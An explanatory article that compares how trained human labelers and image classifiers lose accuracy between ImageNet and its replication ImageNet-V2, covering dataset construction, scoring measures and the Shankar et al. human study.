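# Human accuracy on natural dataset shifts: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and objects in unusual poses

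## What is a natural dataset shift, and how is accuracy compared across one?

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows, using a fixed list of classes. Researchers judge a classification model by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs that were not used to train it. The test set is meant to represent other photographs the model might be given, so a model that scores 80% on it should score about 80% on a new collection of the same kind. In practice, most models score lower, even when the people who gather the new collection follow the original procedure as closely as they can and don't alter the pictures.

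A natural dataset shift is a difference between two sets of unmanipulated images of the same classes that arises from how, where or when people gathered them. When models lose accuracy across such a shift, the new photographs may be harder for any viewer or have worse labels. They may also be just as easy for someone who knows the classes, but lack something in the old photographs that the models depend on. Testing people on the same two sets is one way to distinguish these explanations. Researchers have done this with trained labelers on ImageNet and its replication ImageNet-V2, and with less practised people on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in varied rooms and positions. Others have shown observers objects in orientations that people rarely see.

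### ImageNet and its accuracy scores

ImageNet is a database of some 14 million photographs, organised by the nouns in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English. In papers about classification, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset used for a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how this subset was built. It has had the same 1,000 classes since 2012, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept private. Anyone can score a model on the validation set as often as they like, and most papers report that score, so researchers usually use the validation set as the "original test set" when they compare old and new accuracy.

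Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, divided the 1,000 classes into 590 of objects, such as mugs, which nearly everyone can recognise, and 410 of animals and other organisms. They counted 118 dog breeds, while Russakovsky and colleagues counted 120. The organisers had replaced other classes with 90 breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions. The breeds lower human scores substantially because very few people can tell so many kinds of dog apart.

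Every image has one label. To produce it, the organisers searched several image search engines for the name of a class and showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each worker saw the definition of one class and marked the images that contained it. Workers were not asked which of the 1,000 classes fitted an image best, or what else was in it. The label therefore names one thing in the picture, usually what the organisers had searched for, which may not be the most prominent thing. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the images.

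In an example from Shankar and colleagues, a photograph shows a desk with a screen and a coffee mug on it. All three are ImageNet classes, but the dataset gives only the label "desk". Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's best guess matches the dataset's one label, so a best guess of "coffee mug" counts as an error. Top-5 accuracy allows five guesses and counts the image as correct if any of them matches the label, so a model that lists coffee mug, screen, mouse, lamp and desk is correct. Multi-label accuracy uses a single guess but accepts any label that reviewers have judged correct for the image. Here "coffee mug", "screen" and "desk" would all be correct, and "teapot" would be an error.

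The competition's organisers used top-5 accuracy to reduce the problem of images with several objects, but allowing five guesses also makes some hard distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, and a model that recognises a turtle can name all five. Across the 72 models Shankar and colleagues examined, multi-label accuracy was higher than top-1 accuracy by a median of 8.9 percentage points and lower than top-5 accuracy by a median of 7.4. The models ranked in almost the same order whichever score was used. The choice of score matters more for people, since someone looking at the desk photograph cannot know which of three correct names the dataset uses as its label.

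### Natural shifts and artificial distortions

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a dataset shift natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images. Much of the research on robustness uses what the paper calls synthetic shifts, in which an experimenter adds noise, blur, simulated fog or compression to existing test images, or computes a tiny alteration designed to fool a model.

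When experimenters distort an image, they know exactly what has changed and can control how strong the change is, and the image keeps the label of the original photograph. Nobody can specify exactly what changes in a natural shift. Every photograph and label is new, so worse labelling or fussier selection could lower a score even if the objects are just as recognisable. Experiments with distortions are also a poor guide to natural shifts, at least for models. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

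Some other shifts that are counted as natural are less useful for comparing models with people. The makers of ImageNet-A, for example, downloaded ordinary photographs and kept, unmodified, those that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Anyone who can recognise the objects will therefore score higher than ResNet-50 on these images. A fair comparison needs a test set whose makers chose the images without looking at any model's predictions.

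### How Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set

ImageNet-V2 meets that condition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the process used to build the ImageNet validation set closely enough that models should score the same on the new images. They ran no model on those images until they had finished choosing them.

They began with Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the validation images. Using the WordNet synonyms of each class as search terms, they looked for photographs taken and uploaded in the year after 11 July 2012, a date just after the final competition data was released. They did not search the original period because its good pictures might already have been in ImageNet, although doing so would have avoided any change over time. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's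 "relevance" ranking might have relied on models trained on ImageNet, and would then have favoured pictures that are easy for such models to classify. For classes with too few usable pictures, they widened the search, sometimes to a second year or to translated search terms. This produced 208,145 candidates.

Most of these were unsuitable, so crowd workers sorted them, as in the original project. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the name and definition of one class, and selected the images that contained it, regardless of clutter or other objects but excluding drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged every image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. If seven out of ten mark a photograph as containing a nail, its selection frequency for "nail" is 0.7. Selection frequency depends on the wording of the class as well as the picture.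 Images of African elephants tended to score between 0.8 and 1.0, whereas those for "nail", the fastener, scored much lower because many workers had fingernails in mind.

Recht and colleagues also hid at least six images from the old validation set in each grid, so that the same workers would provide selection frequencies for both old and new images. They needed this because nobody had published the level of agreement that the ImageNet team required for each class, and the workers from 2010 to 2012 were no longer available. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

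From the pool of candidates they drew three test sets of 10,000 images each, ten per class:

- *MatchedFrequency* imitates the old validation set. For each class the team sorted the hidden validation images into five bands of selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and then drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old images of a class lay in the top band, four of its ten new images came from there.
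- *Threshold0.7* takes ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
- *TopImages* takes the ten images of each class with the highest selection frequency.

The authors then reviewed every image themselves, alongside examples from the old set, and replaced wrong images and near-duplicates. They also removed some images that were unlike the old ones. About half of the first "great white shark" images, for instance, showed museum models or statues, which are rarer in the original. MatchedFrequency went through 33 rounds of review. The reviewing raised model accuracy by about 4 points, so it cannot have made the new set hard.

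The name ImageNet-V2 without further qualification means MatchedFrequency, which is still in regular use. For example, *U-JEPA* (2026), a paper on training models with images and text, reports results on its 10,000 images. However, the match relies on frequencies estimated from about ten workers, and these estimates are noisy enough to bias it.

### What the models scored

Every model that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on MatchedFrequency than on the original validation set. They calculated the accuracy drop by subtracting accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the original, and found drops of 11 to 14 percentage points in top-1 accuracy. PNASNet, the best model on the original set, went from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's turn to deep learning, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues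 equate with about five years of progress.

The other two versions gave very different results, although they came from the same pool of photographs and the same workers.

| Version of the new test set | Change in top-1 accuracy, averaged over models (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy, averaged over models (points) | Mean selection frequency of its images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |
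| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images that most workers accepted, but average top-1 accuracy varies by about 14 points across them. This is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

The losses on MatchedFrequency are also strikingly regular. Plotted with old accuracy on one axis and new accuracy on the other, the models lie close to a straight line:

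new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. A model at 70% on the old set should reach about 57.5% on the new one, and a model at 80% about 68.6%. Each point gained on the old test set has thus brought slightly more than a point on the new one, and the better models lose a little less.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model that could produce such a line, but warned against taking it for the true explanation. In the model, each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy on that set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies puts them on the probit scale, where the new score is a linear function of the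 old one. If both sets have the same spread of difficulty, moving to the harder set subtracts the same constant from every classifier's probit score. Real scores come fairly close to this. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits better on the probit scale than on the ordinary one, over old accuracies from 21% to 83%.

### Did the old test set wear out?

The obvious possible cause of the drop was overuse of the original validation set. For years researchers had tried out designs and settings on the same 50,000 images and kept whatever scored best. A model chosen this way may suit those images and do worse on others. Recht and colleagues therefore split the drop into three parts, due to chance in drawing the new sample, adaptation to the old images, and real differences between the old and new kinds of image.

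Chance is unlikely to explain a large drop in accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval extends at most about two.

Their argument against adaptation was more indirect. Later models have been through more rounds of tuning than earlier ones. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the later models should have gained more on the old test set than on the new one, and the line would flatten towards the top, with a slope below 1. The slope they measured was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19, and the order of the models was nearly the same on both sets. A slope a little above 1 is also about what the difficulty model predicts if the new images are uniformly harder and tuning has no effect.

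A second check supported the same conclusion. The researchers retrained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding back a different 50,000 of the original training images and testing on those. Top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% every time, practically the same as on the validation set (92.5%), while on MatchedFrequency it was 84.7%. If the model's design had suited only the validation images, accuracy should have been lower on the held-back images. The check is imperfect, because people also tune models to learn the training images well.

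"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" acknowledges that tuning might have added the same amount to every model's drop in accuracy, which would leave the slope unchanged. Detecting this would require images set aside when the original dataset was collected, and the paper knows of none. Still, the table above makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. The models had not seen the TopImages photographs before either, yet they did better on them than on the old validation set, so novelty alone evidently does not lower accuracy by 12 points. The paper's leading hypothesis is that small differences in how people selected images made MatchedFrequency harder, though it could not identify what in the images was responsible.

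### Why the question about people is about the drop

One dataset is harder than another only relative to whoever is classifying it, and the difficulty model assumes that a single scale of difficulty applies to every classifier. Whether that scale also applies to people is an empirical question. The answer depends mainly on how much accuracy people lose between the two sets, and much less on how high they score on either.

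A person's accuracy on ImageNet depends on circumstances that have little to do with vision. People will score higher if they have spent weeks learning to tell terriers apart, or if they may look at example pictures or take ten minutes over an image. An experimenter can raise or lower accuracy by changing the instructions. But most of these circumstances affect both test sets alike, so they largely cancel out in the difference between the two scores. Shankar and colleagues left open whether people with less training, who would probably score lower, are equally robust to the shift. If they are, human robustness is more stable than human accuracy.

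A small experiment by Recht and colleagues already shows this pattern. They had also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten everyday classes, and models scored between 3 and 15 points lower on the new set. They took roughly the 5% of images in each set that the largest number of models got wrong (500 old, 115 new), mixed them, and asked nine graduate students to label them without knowing which were which. The students scored between 67% and 85% on the old images. Individual changes on the new images ranged from a 4-point drop to a 5-point gain, with an average gain of 0.8 points. Recht and colleagues called the study preliminary, and with only 115 new images, each student's change is little more than noise. Still, the students showed no common drop, even though their scores on the old images differed by up to 18 points.

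Unlike accuracy on a single test set, the drop in human accuracy can also show that a shift need not make a classifier less accurate. If people who know the classes score as well on the new images as on the old, then the new images are recognisable, their labels are mostly sound, and it is possible to classify both sets equally well. Shankar and colleagues found that the accuracies of five trained labelers on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 agreed to within about one percentage point. A model may be more accurate than a person on both sets and still lose far more accuracy between them. Taori and colleagues give the example of two imaginary models, one that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust because its accuracy falls less, although the second is more accurate on both test sets.

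### Accuracy drop, error ratio and effective robustness

Two scores can also be compared by the error ratio, which is the error rate on the new test set divided by the error rate on the original one. When one of the scores is close to 100%, using this ratio instead of subtraction can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and a person's falls from 98% to 95%. The model drops 10 points and the person drops 3, so the person does better by subtraction. But the model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.5, while the person's rises from 2% to 5%, a ratio of 2.5, so the person does worse by the error ratio.

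Both measures are valid, but when someone makes only 2% errors, a shift that lowers their score by a few points can still multiply their errors. In the difficulty model, subtracting 0.35 on the probit scale, about what the better models of 2019 lost on ImageNet-V2, lowers a score of 80% by 11 points, to 68.9%, and a score of 98% by only 2.4 points, to 95.6%. A small human drop near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it is compared with the drop expected there.

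The same ambiguity affects claims of progress among models. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an image model that learns its features without labels, and reported 88.4% on the validation set and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2 after the addition of a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. Next to three of the models from 2019 its record looks like this, with the last three columns worked out from the published accuracies:

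| Model | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ImageNet-V2 top-1 (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Error ratio | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 1.52 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 1.60 | 0.30 |

The accuracy drop has shrunk by almost half since AlexNet, but the error ratio has risen and the loss on the probit scale has hardly changed. Higher scores alone would produce most of the apparent improvement in the drop.

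Error ratios are also unreliable when accuracy is near 100%, because human studies use small samples and the ratio then depends on a handful of images. A person who makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 old images and 15 on 1,000 new ones has an error ratio of 1.5 and an accuracy drop of half a percentage point, but the five extra mistakes could easily be luck.

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which takes the old score into account. It is a classifier's accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy that the line through ordinary models predicts from its score on the old one. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large or small its drop in accuracy.

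On natural dataset shifts, they found that nearly all models sat on or close to the line. The main exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on far more images than the standard ImageNet set contains, and the examples they give were only one or two points above the line. The measure also works for people, but the line is an extrapolation for anyone who outscores every model on the old test set. Not every paper defines effective robustness this way. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for new accuracy divided by old accuracy, which doesn't involve a line.

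## Do trained people lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2?

The first published test of people on ImageNet came five years before ImageNet-V2 and used only images from the original competition, so it can't be used to measure a drop in accuracy between the two test sets. But the large gap between its two human scores shows why Shankar and colleagues prepared their labelers so thoroughly before testing them on both sets.

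### The first human baseline

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test image beside the full list of 1,000 classes. The person chose five classes, so the score is top-5 accuracy, as in the competition. The list grouped related classes together, showed 13 training images for each class, and let people search by name. Even so, people without practice found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that the right class was on the list.

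The team therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% of them wrong. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, had error rates of 6.8% and 5.8% on the same two samples. It made more errors than the first annotator and about half as many as the second.

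Practice probably explains much of this difference. The less practised annotator had overlooked the correct class in almost half of their errors, compared with about a quarter for the other. The two also tended to mislabel different images. Of the 204 images that both labelled, 25 were mislabelled by only one of them and 5 by both.

Russakovsky and colleagues then sorted the mistakes that the better annotator and GoogLeNet had made on the 1,500 images. Fine distinctions, mostly between kinds of animal, accounted for 37% of the human errors and 7% of the model's. Another 5% of the human errors occurred because 13 examples of a class did not show its full variety. Someone who has seen only black Kelpies, for example, may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet had more trouble with how an object appeared in the photograph. It failed on 22 images because the object was small or thin, such as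 the sunglasses on a standing person, and on about 6 because the object was a toy, a statue or a drawing. The annotator made no errors of either kind. Most of the human errors came from not knowing the classes well enough, which a new set of photographs should not make better or worse.

The better annotator's 5.1% soon became the standard figure for human performance. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the competition's test set and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance. They reached it by combining several networks, and their best single network had an error of 5.71%. The combined networks led the annotator by 0.16 points, but an error rate measured on 1,500 images has a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way, so the comparison could not show which was better, even ignoring that it involved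 only one person. When Shankar and colleagues later scored models and people by multi-label accuracy, their five labelers scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015.

### Preparing the answer key and the labelers

In November 2018, Shankar and colleagues began building an answer key for scoring multi-label accuracy. They took 20,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and 20,683 from the three versions of ImageNet-V2, and collected the top prediction for each image from 72 models published between 2012 and 2018. The models produced 182,597 different predictions, an average of about 4.5 per image. Three members of the team, known as labelers A, B and C, spent three months judging whether each prediction was correct.

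Even an image of a single object could have several correct labels, because some classes overlap. ImageNet has a class "tusker" for any animal with visible tusks, so most pictures of elephants with tusks have at least two correct labels. Other pictures were unclear, such as a shore that might belong to a lake or to the sea. In all, 18.2% of the validation images had more than one correct label, and those images had 2.3 correct labels on average.

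Labelers A, B and C had now seen every image that might appear in the test, and they stayed away from the data for six months. In October 2019, two more authors, D and E, who had not seen the test images, joined them for training. All five trained on other images from the ImageNet validation set, and none trained on ImageNet-V2.

The training addressed the weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had found. To learn fine distinctions, the labelers practiced on single groups of animals, including terriers, monkeys, insects and rays, and were told at once whether each answer was right. They discussed difficult classes as a group and consulted the American Kennel Club's descriptions of dog breeds. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with particularly hard pictures. The labelers recorded what they learned in a 400-page guide with detailed entries for 431 classes. To avoid overlooking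 a class, they could search for it by name or browse a diagram of the whole hierarchy. They could also look at 100 training images per class, instead of 13.

The test consisted of 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2, shuffled together, with one image per class from each set. Each person labeled all 2,000 over 28 days, giving one answer per image with no time limit. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but some images took up to 40 minutes. The median labeler spent 36 hours on the whole task, or about 65 seconds per image.

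The answer key covered only classes that a model had guessed, so a person's correct answer would have been marked wrong if no model had guessed it. All five labelers therefore reviewed the human answers too. They could not look up their own answers, and the team mixed in model guesses so that reviewers would not know whether a person or a model had proposed a label. The review added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images and modified those of 239, partly because the labelers now knew the classes better than A, B and C had in 2018.

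### What five people and three models scored

The table compares the five labelers with three of the models. ResNet-50 is a standard network from 2015. AdvProp and FixRes were the strongest models in the comparison, and FixRes was first trained on a billion Instagram images. The accuracies and drops are the published figures, and the last three columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| | ImageNet multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet-V2 multi-label accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | 95% margin on the drop (points) | Error ratio | Loss on the probit scale |
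|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | ±3.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | ±2.5 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | ±2.3 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | ±2.4 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | ±2.0 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | ±1.6 | 0.9 | −0.06 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | ±1.9 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | ±1.5 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

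None of the five people lost as much as one point of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while every model in the study lost at least about five. Human A, the least accurate of the five people, scored below both AdvProp and FixRes on the original images but above both on ImageNet-V2.

High starting accuracy does not explain why people's accuracy drops so little on ImageNet-V2, though it does explain why the drops shrink across successive models. Human D and the model FixRes had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 95.7% and 95.5%. On ImageNet-V2, Human D's error rate rose from 4.3% to 5.2%, while FixRes's rose from 4.5% to 10.4%. The error rate of Human E, who made the fewest errors on ImageNet, rose from 2.7% to 3.5%.

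It is less certain whether people or models were more accurate on the original images. Humans C, D and E all scored above FixRes, but Human D's lead was only two images in a thousand. Shankar and colleagues compared Human E with FixRes using McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly, and obtained a p-value of 0.037. This is not strong evidence, because Human E was the best of five people. The evidence for a human lead is much stronger on ImageNet-V2, where even Human B, who came fourth, outscored FixRes with a p-value of 0.0002.

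### How small a drop could the test have detected?

Shankar and colleagues write that people achieve "the same accuracy" on both sets. With 1,000 images per set, an experiment can only show that any drop is too small to detect. For two separate samples, the standard error of the drop is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/1000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1000 ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on the old and new images, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For Human E this gives 1.5 points, so the true drop could plausibly lie anywhere between a gain of 0.8 points and a loss of 2.2. The margin is wider for people who make more errors, and reaches 2.4 points for Human A.

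Four of the five people scored slightly lower on ImageNet-V2, and the average drop was 0.5 points. Averaging reduces the margin of error only somewhat, because all five labelled the same images and a few unusually hard ones in one set would have affected everyone. The margin of error on the average is between 0.9 and 1.9 points, depending on how much their errors overlap. The results are therefore compatible with either no human drop or a real drop of about a point.

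The human results are not compatible with a drop like the models'. If Human A had lost between 0.31 and 0.44 on the probit scale, as the three models did, accuracy would have fallen by 5.7 to 8.8 points, but the upper end of Human A's interval is 3.2. The margin is smaller for Human E, where the same calculation predicts a fall of 2.6 to 4.2 points and the upper end of the interval is 2.2.

It would take a much larger experiment to tell whether people lose a little accuracy or none. At Human E's accuracy, a study would need around 9,600 images per set for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.7 points. That is almost all of ImageNet-V2, and at the pace of the 2020 study, the labeling would take each labeler about 350 hours.

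### Dogs, objects and quickly labelled images

Shankar and colleagues also scored everyone on three smaller groups of images. They left out the dog breeds, then kept only the 590 classes of objects, and finally kept only the images that the labelers took a median of at most 60 seconds to label. Each cell of the table gives the percentage multi-label accuracy on ImageNet, then on ImageNet-V2.

| | Without dogs | Objects only | Quickly labelled images |
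|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 → 76.8 | 82.5 → 72.8 | 86.8 → 79.6 |
| AdvProp | 94.1 → 89.3 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 94.9 → 91.3 |
| FixRes | 96.0 → 90.1 | 95.0 → 89.1 | 96.2 → 92.3 |
| Human A | 94.2 → 93.4 | 97.0 → 96.7 | 97.6 → 97.5 |
| Human B | 96.9 → 96.0 | 98.3 → 97.8 | 98.5 → 98.5 |
| Human C | 98.4 → 98.6 | 99.1 → 99.8 | 99.1 → 99.7 |
| Human D | 97.3 → 96.6 | 98.8 → 98.4 | 99.3 → 98.3 |
| Human E | 98.7 → 97.3 | 98.8 → 97.0 | 99.5 → 98.6 |

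Leaving out the dogs raised human accuracy by an average of almost two points on both sets. To check that this wasn't due to chance, the team left out 118 random classes a thousand times, and the gain was smaller every time. On objects alone, human accuracy rose by more than three points, while FixRes's fell by half a point. So the human disadvantage on the full test comes almost entirely from animals. On the object images of ImageNet-V2, all five people outscored the best model by at least 7 points.

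The drops barely change from one group to the next, with one exception. Human E's error rate on objects rose from 1.2% to 3.0%, a ratio of 2.5, compared with 2.2 for FixRes on the same images. This is weak evidence that the most accurate labeler was no more robust than a model, because it rests on about 7 errors on one set and 18 on the other. The 1.8-point drop in accuracy has a margin of 1.6 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance, and it is the largest of twenty human drops (five people, each with four scores). Human C's error rate on the same images fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. For all five people together, the error rate on objects rose from 1.6% to 2.1%, a ratio of 1.3.

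The quickly labelled images were easier for the models as well as for the people. FixRes dropped by 3.9 points on them instead of 5.9. The labelers quickly labelled 756 of the ImageNet images but only 714 of those from ImageNet-V2, which suggests that ImageNet-V2 may be slightly harder for people in a way that accuracy does not measure. The difference is borderline statistically significant. If it is real, people may have kept their accuracy up partly by taking longer over the new photographs, which an image classifier running a fixed computation cannot do.

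People and models also failed on different pictures. Of the 2,000 images, all five people got ten wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got 27 wrong, 19 of them pictures of objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. The other 25 images that every model got wrong were recognisable, since at least one person named each of them correctly.

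### Could the design have hidden a human drop?

The five labelers were all authors of the study, which is not ideal. Shankar and colleagues explain that it would have been difficult to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. Four of the paper's six authors had also created ImageNet-V2, so at least three of the five labelers had helped to build one of the two test sets they were comparing. They knew what result would be interesting and had seen many of the images before.

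Each of these worries matters only if it could affect one set more than the other. A, B and C had reviewed about 20,000 images of each kind, so anyone who remembered images from that first review would have remembered both kinds. The makers of ImageNet-V2 had also checked its images by hand while building it, so they may have remembered those better, which could have hidden a drop. The best evidence against this comes from labelers D and E, who had not seen the test images and lost 0.9 and 0.7 points, about the same as A and B. They were also among the three most accurate people on both sets. But with only two such labelers, a difference of a point or two between people who had and had not seen the images would have gone unnoticed.

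The practice and the example images probably increased the labelers' drop in accuracy rather than reduced it. The labelers trained on pictures from the original validation set, and the 100 examples per class came from the original training set. If ImageNet's photographs have something distinctive that helps with recognising others like them, the labelers could have learned it, which should have raised their scores on the old images more than on the new ones. The models, which had trained on the same collection, did show a larger drop.

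The effect of unlimited time is harder to dismiss. It raised accuracy on both sets, but people could spend more time on the hardest images, and the number of quickly labelled images suggests that ImageNet-V2 may have needed slightly more time. Among the quickly labelled images, average human accuracy was only 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-V2, which is somewhat reassuring. But people could still spend up to a minute on each of these images, long enough to consult the guide. The study therefore shows what careful people can do with reference material, but it did not measure how well they would recognise the same photographs at a glance.

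The labelers also helped grade their own answers. Hiding each person's answers and mixing in models' guesses made favouritism difficult, but all five had trained together and shared one guide, so they would tend to agree on doubtful cases even when an outsider would disagree. That would raise human scores on both sets. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a five-member panel re-examine the validation images that two newer models seemed to get wrong, and then rescored Human E's original answers. The score rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%. However, one panel member had also worked on the 2020 study, and the human answers for ImageNet-V2 were not rescored.

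The same re-examination suggests that the scoring may understate the models' accuracy. An answer key based on earlier models' predictions will mark a new model wrong when it gives a correct answer that no one has reviewed. The panel found that 44% of one large model's apparent mistakes on ImageNet were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. They found a similar share on ImageNet-V2, 47 in a sample of 100 apparent mistakes. If FixRes's errors shrank by these proportions, its error rates would be about 2.5% and 5.5%. This assumption is generous to the model, because the 2020 team had already reviewed models' predictions. Even so, the drop would be 3 points, more than three times the largest human drop, and the ratio of the two error rates would hardly change.

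### Where newer models stand

Models have since passed the best labeler on the original images. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues measured a multi-label accuracy of 98.6% for a model called Greedy Soups on the 1,000 ImageNet images from the human test, compared with 97.4% for Human E. Human E was still slightly more accurate on objects (99.0% to 98.8%) but three points behind on animals and other organisms. The researchers did not make the same comparison on ImageNet-V2, where the human lead had been largest.

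For newer models, the published ImageNet-V2 scores are mostly top-1 accuracies, which are not directly comparable to the human multi-label scores. *DINOv3* reports such scores for its own model and several other image models. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested general-purpose vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. They asked each model to choose from the list of classes. The first two rows below come from *DINOv3*, and the others come from Ramachandran and colleagues.

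| Model | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ImageNet-V2 top-1 (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9 | 84.2 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 71.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 69.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 75.8 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 54.5 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
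| Llama 3.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The top specialised image models still lose around 7 points. The general-purpose models' results vary far more, and two of these models show no appreciable drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a point higher on the new images. Taken at face value, its accuracy was as stable as that of the five people, though much lower.

Those two results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same developer and tested in the same way, lost 4 points. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of such models depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question and converts the reply into a class. With the same images and labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43% when it had to reproduce a name from the list exactly, and 62% when it could answer freely and software matched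 the answer to the nearest class. The number and order of images in a request also affected the scores. These effects would not change the measured drop if they were equally large on both test sets, but we can't tell whether they were from one score per set.

These general-purpose models are also several generations old now. Two of their successors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, appear in a recent ImageNet-V2 study, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), but as judges of whether the dataset's labels are right. Guo ran 66 conventional classifiers on the 10,000 images and found 726 that all of them misclassified. According to an independent human relabeling, two-thirds of those images had a wrong label. Some of the apparent model error in the table is therefore error in the dataset.

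Studies disagree about how much of the models' drop would remain with better labels. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, all models still lost 5 to 8 points when any correct label counted. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 models in a similar way, and 78 of them had a gap of less than one point, about the same as the trained labelers' gap.

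### The missing test of untrained people

There is much less new data on people than on models. Vasudevan and colleagues reused Human E's answers from the 2020 study instead of testing anyone new, and the newer model scores above have no new human scores to match. The figures for people on ImageNet-V2 therefore still come from five trained authors. Shankar and colleagues proposed testing people with less training, but the later studies described here did not do this. The nearest substitute is Recht and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 experiment with graduate students.

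Testing less practised people on ImageNet-V2 could be decisive despite their lower scores. At an accuracy of 80%, a person affected by the shift as much as the models are would lose about 11 points. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error would be 3.5 points, so a single labeler would be enough to distinguish that loss from no loss. The main practical obstacle, which Russakovsky and colleagues also encountered, is that people cannot choose a class they do not know is an option. A study could avoid this by using only the object classes or by offering a short list of names for each image, but either change would make the task easier than the one the models face.

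## How much of the ImageNet-V2 drop comes from the way its images were selected?

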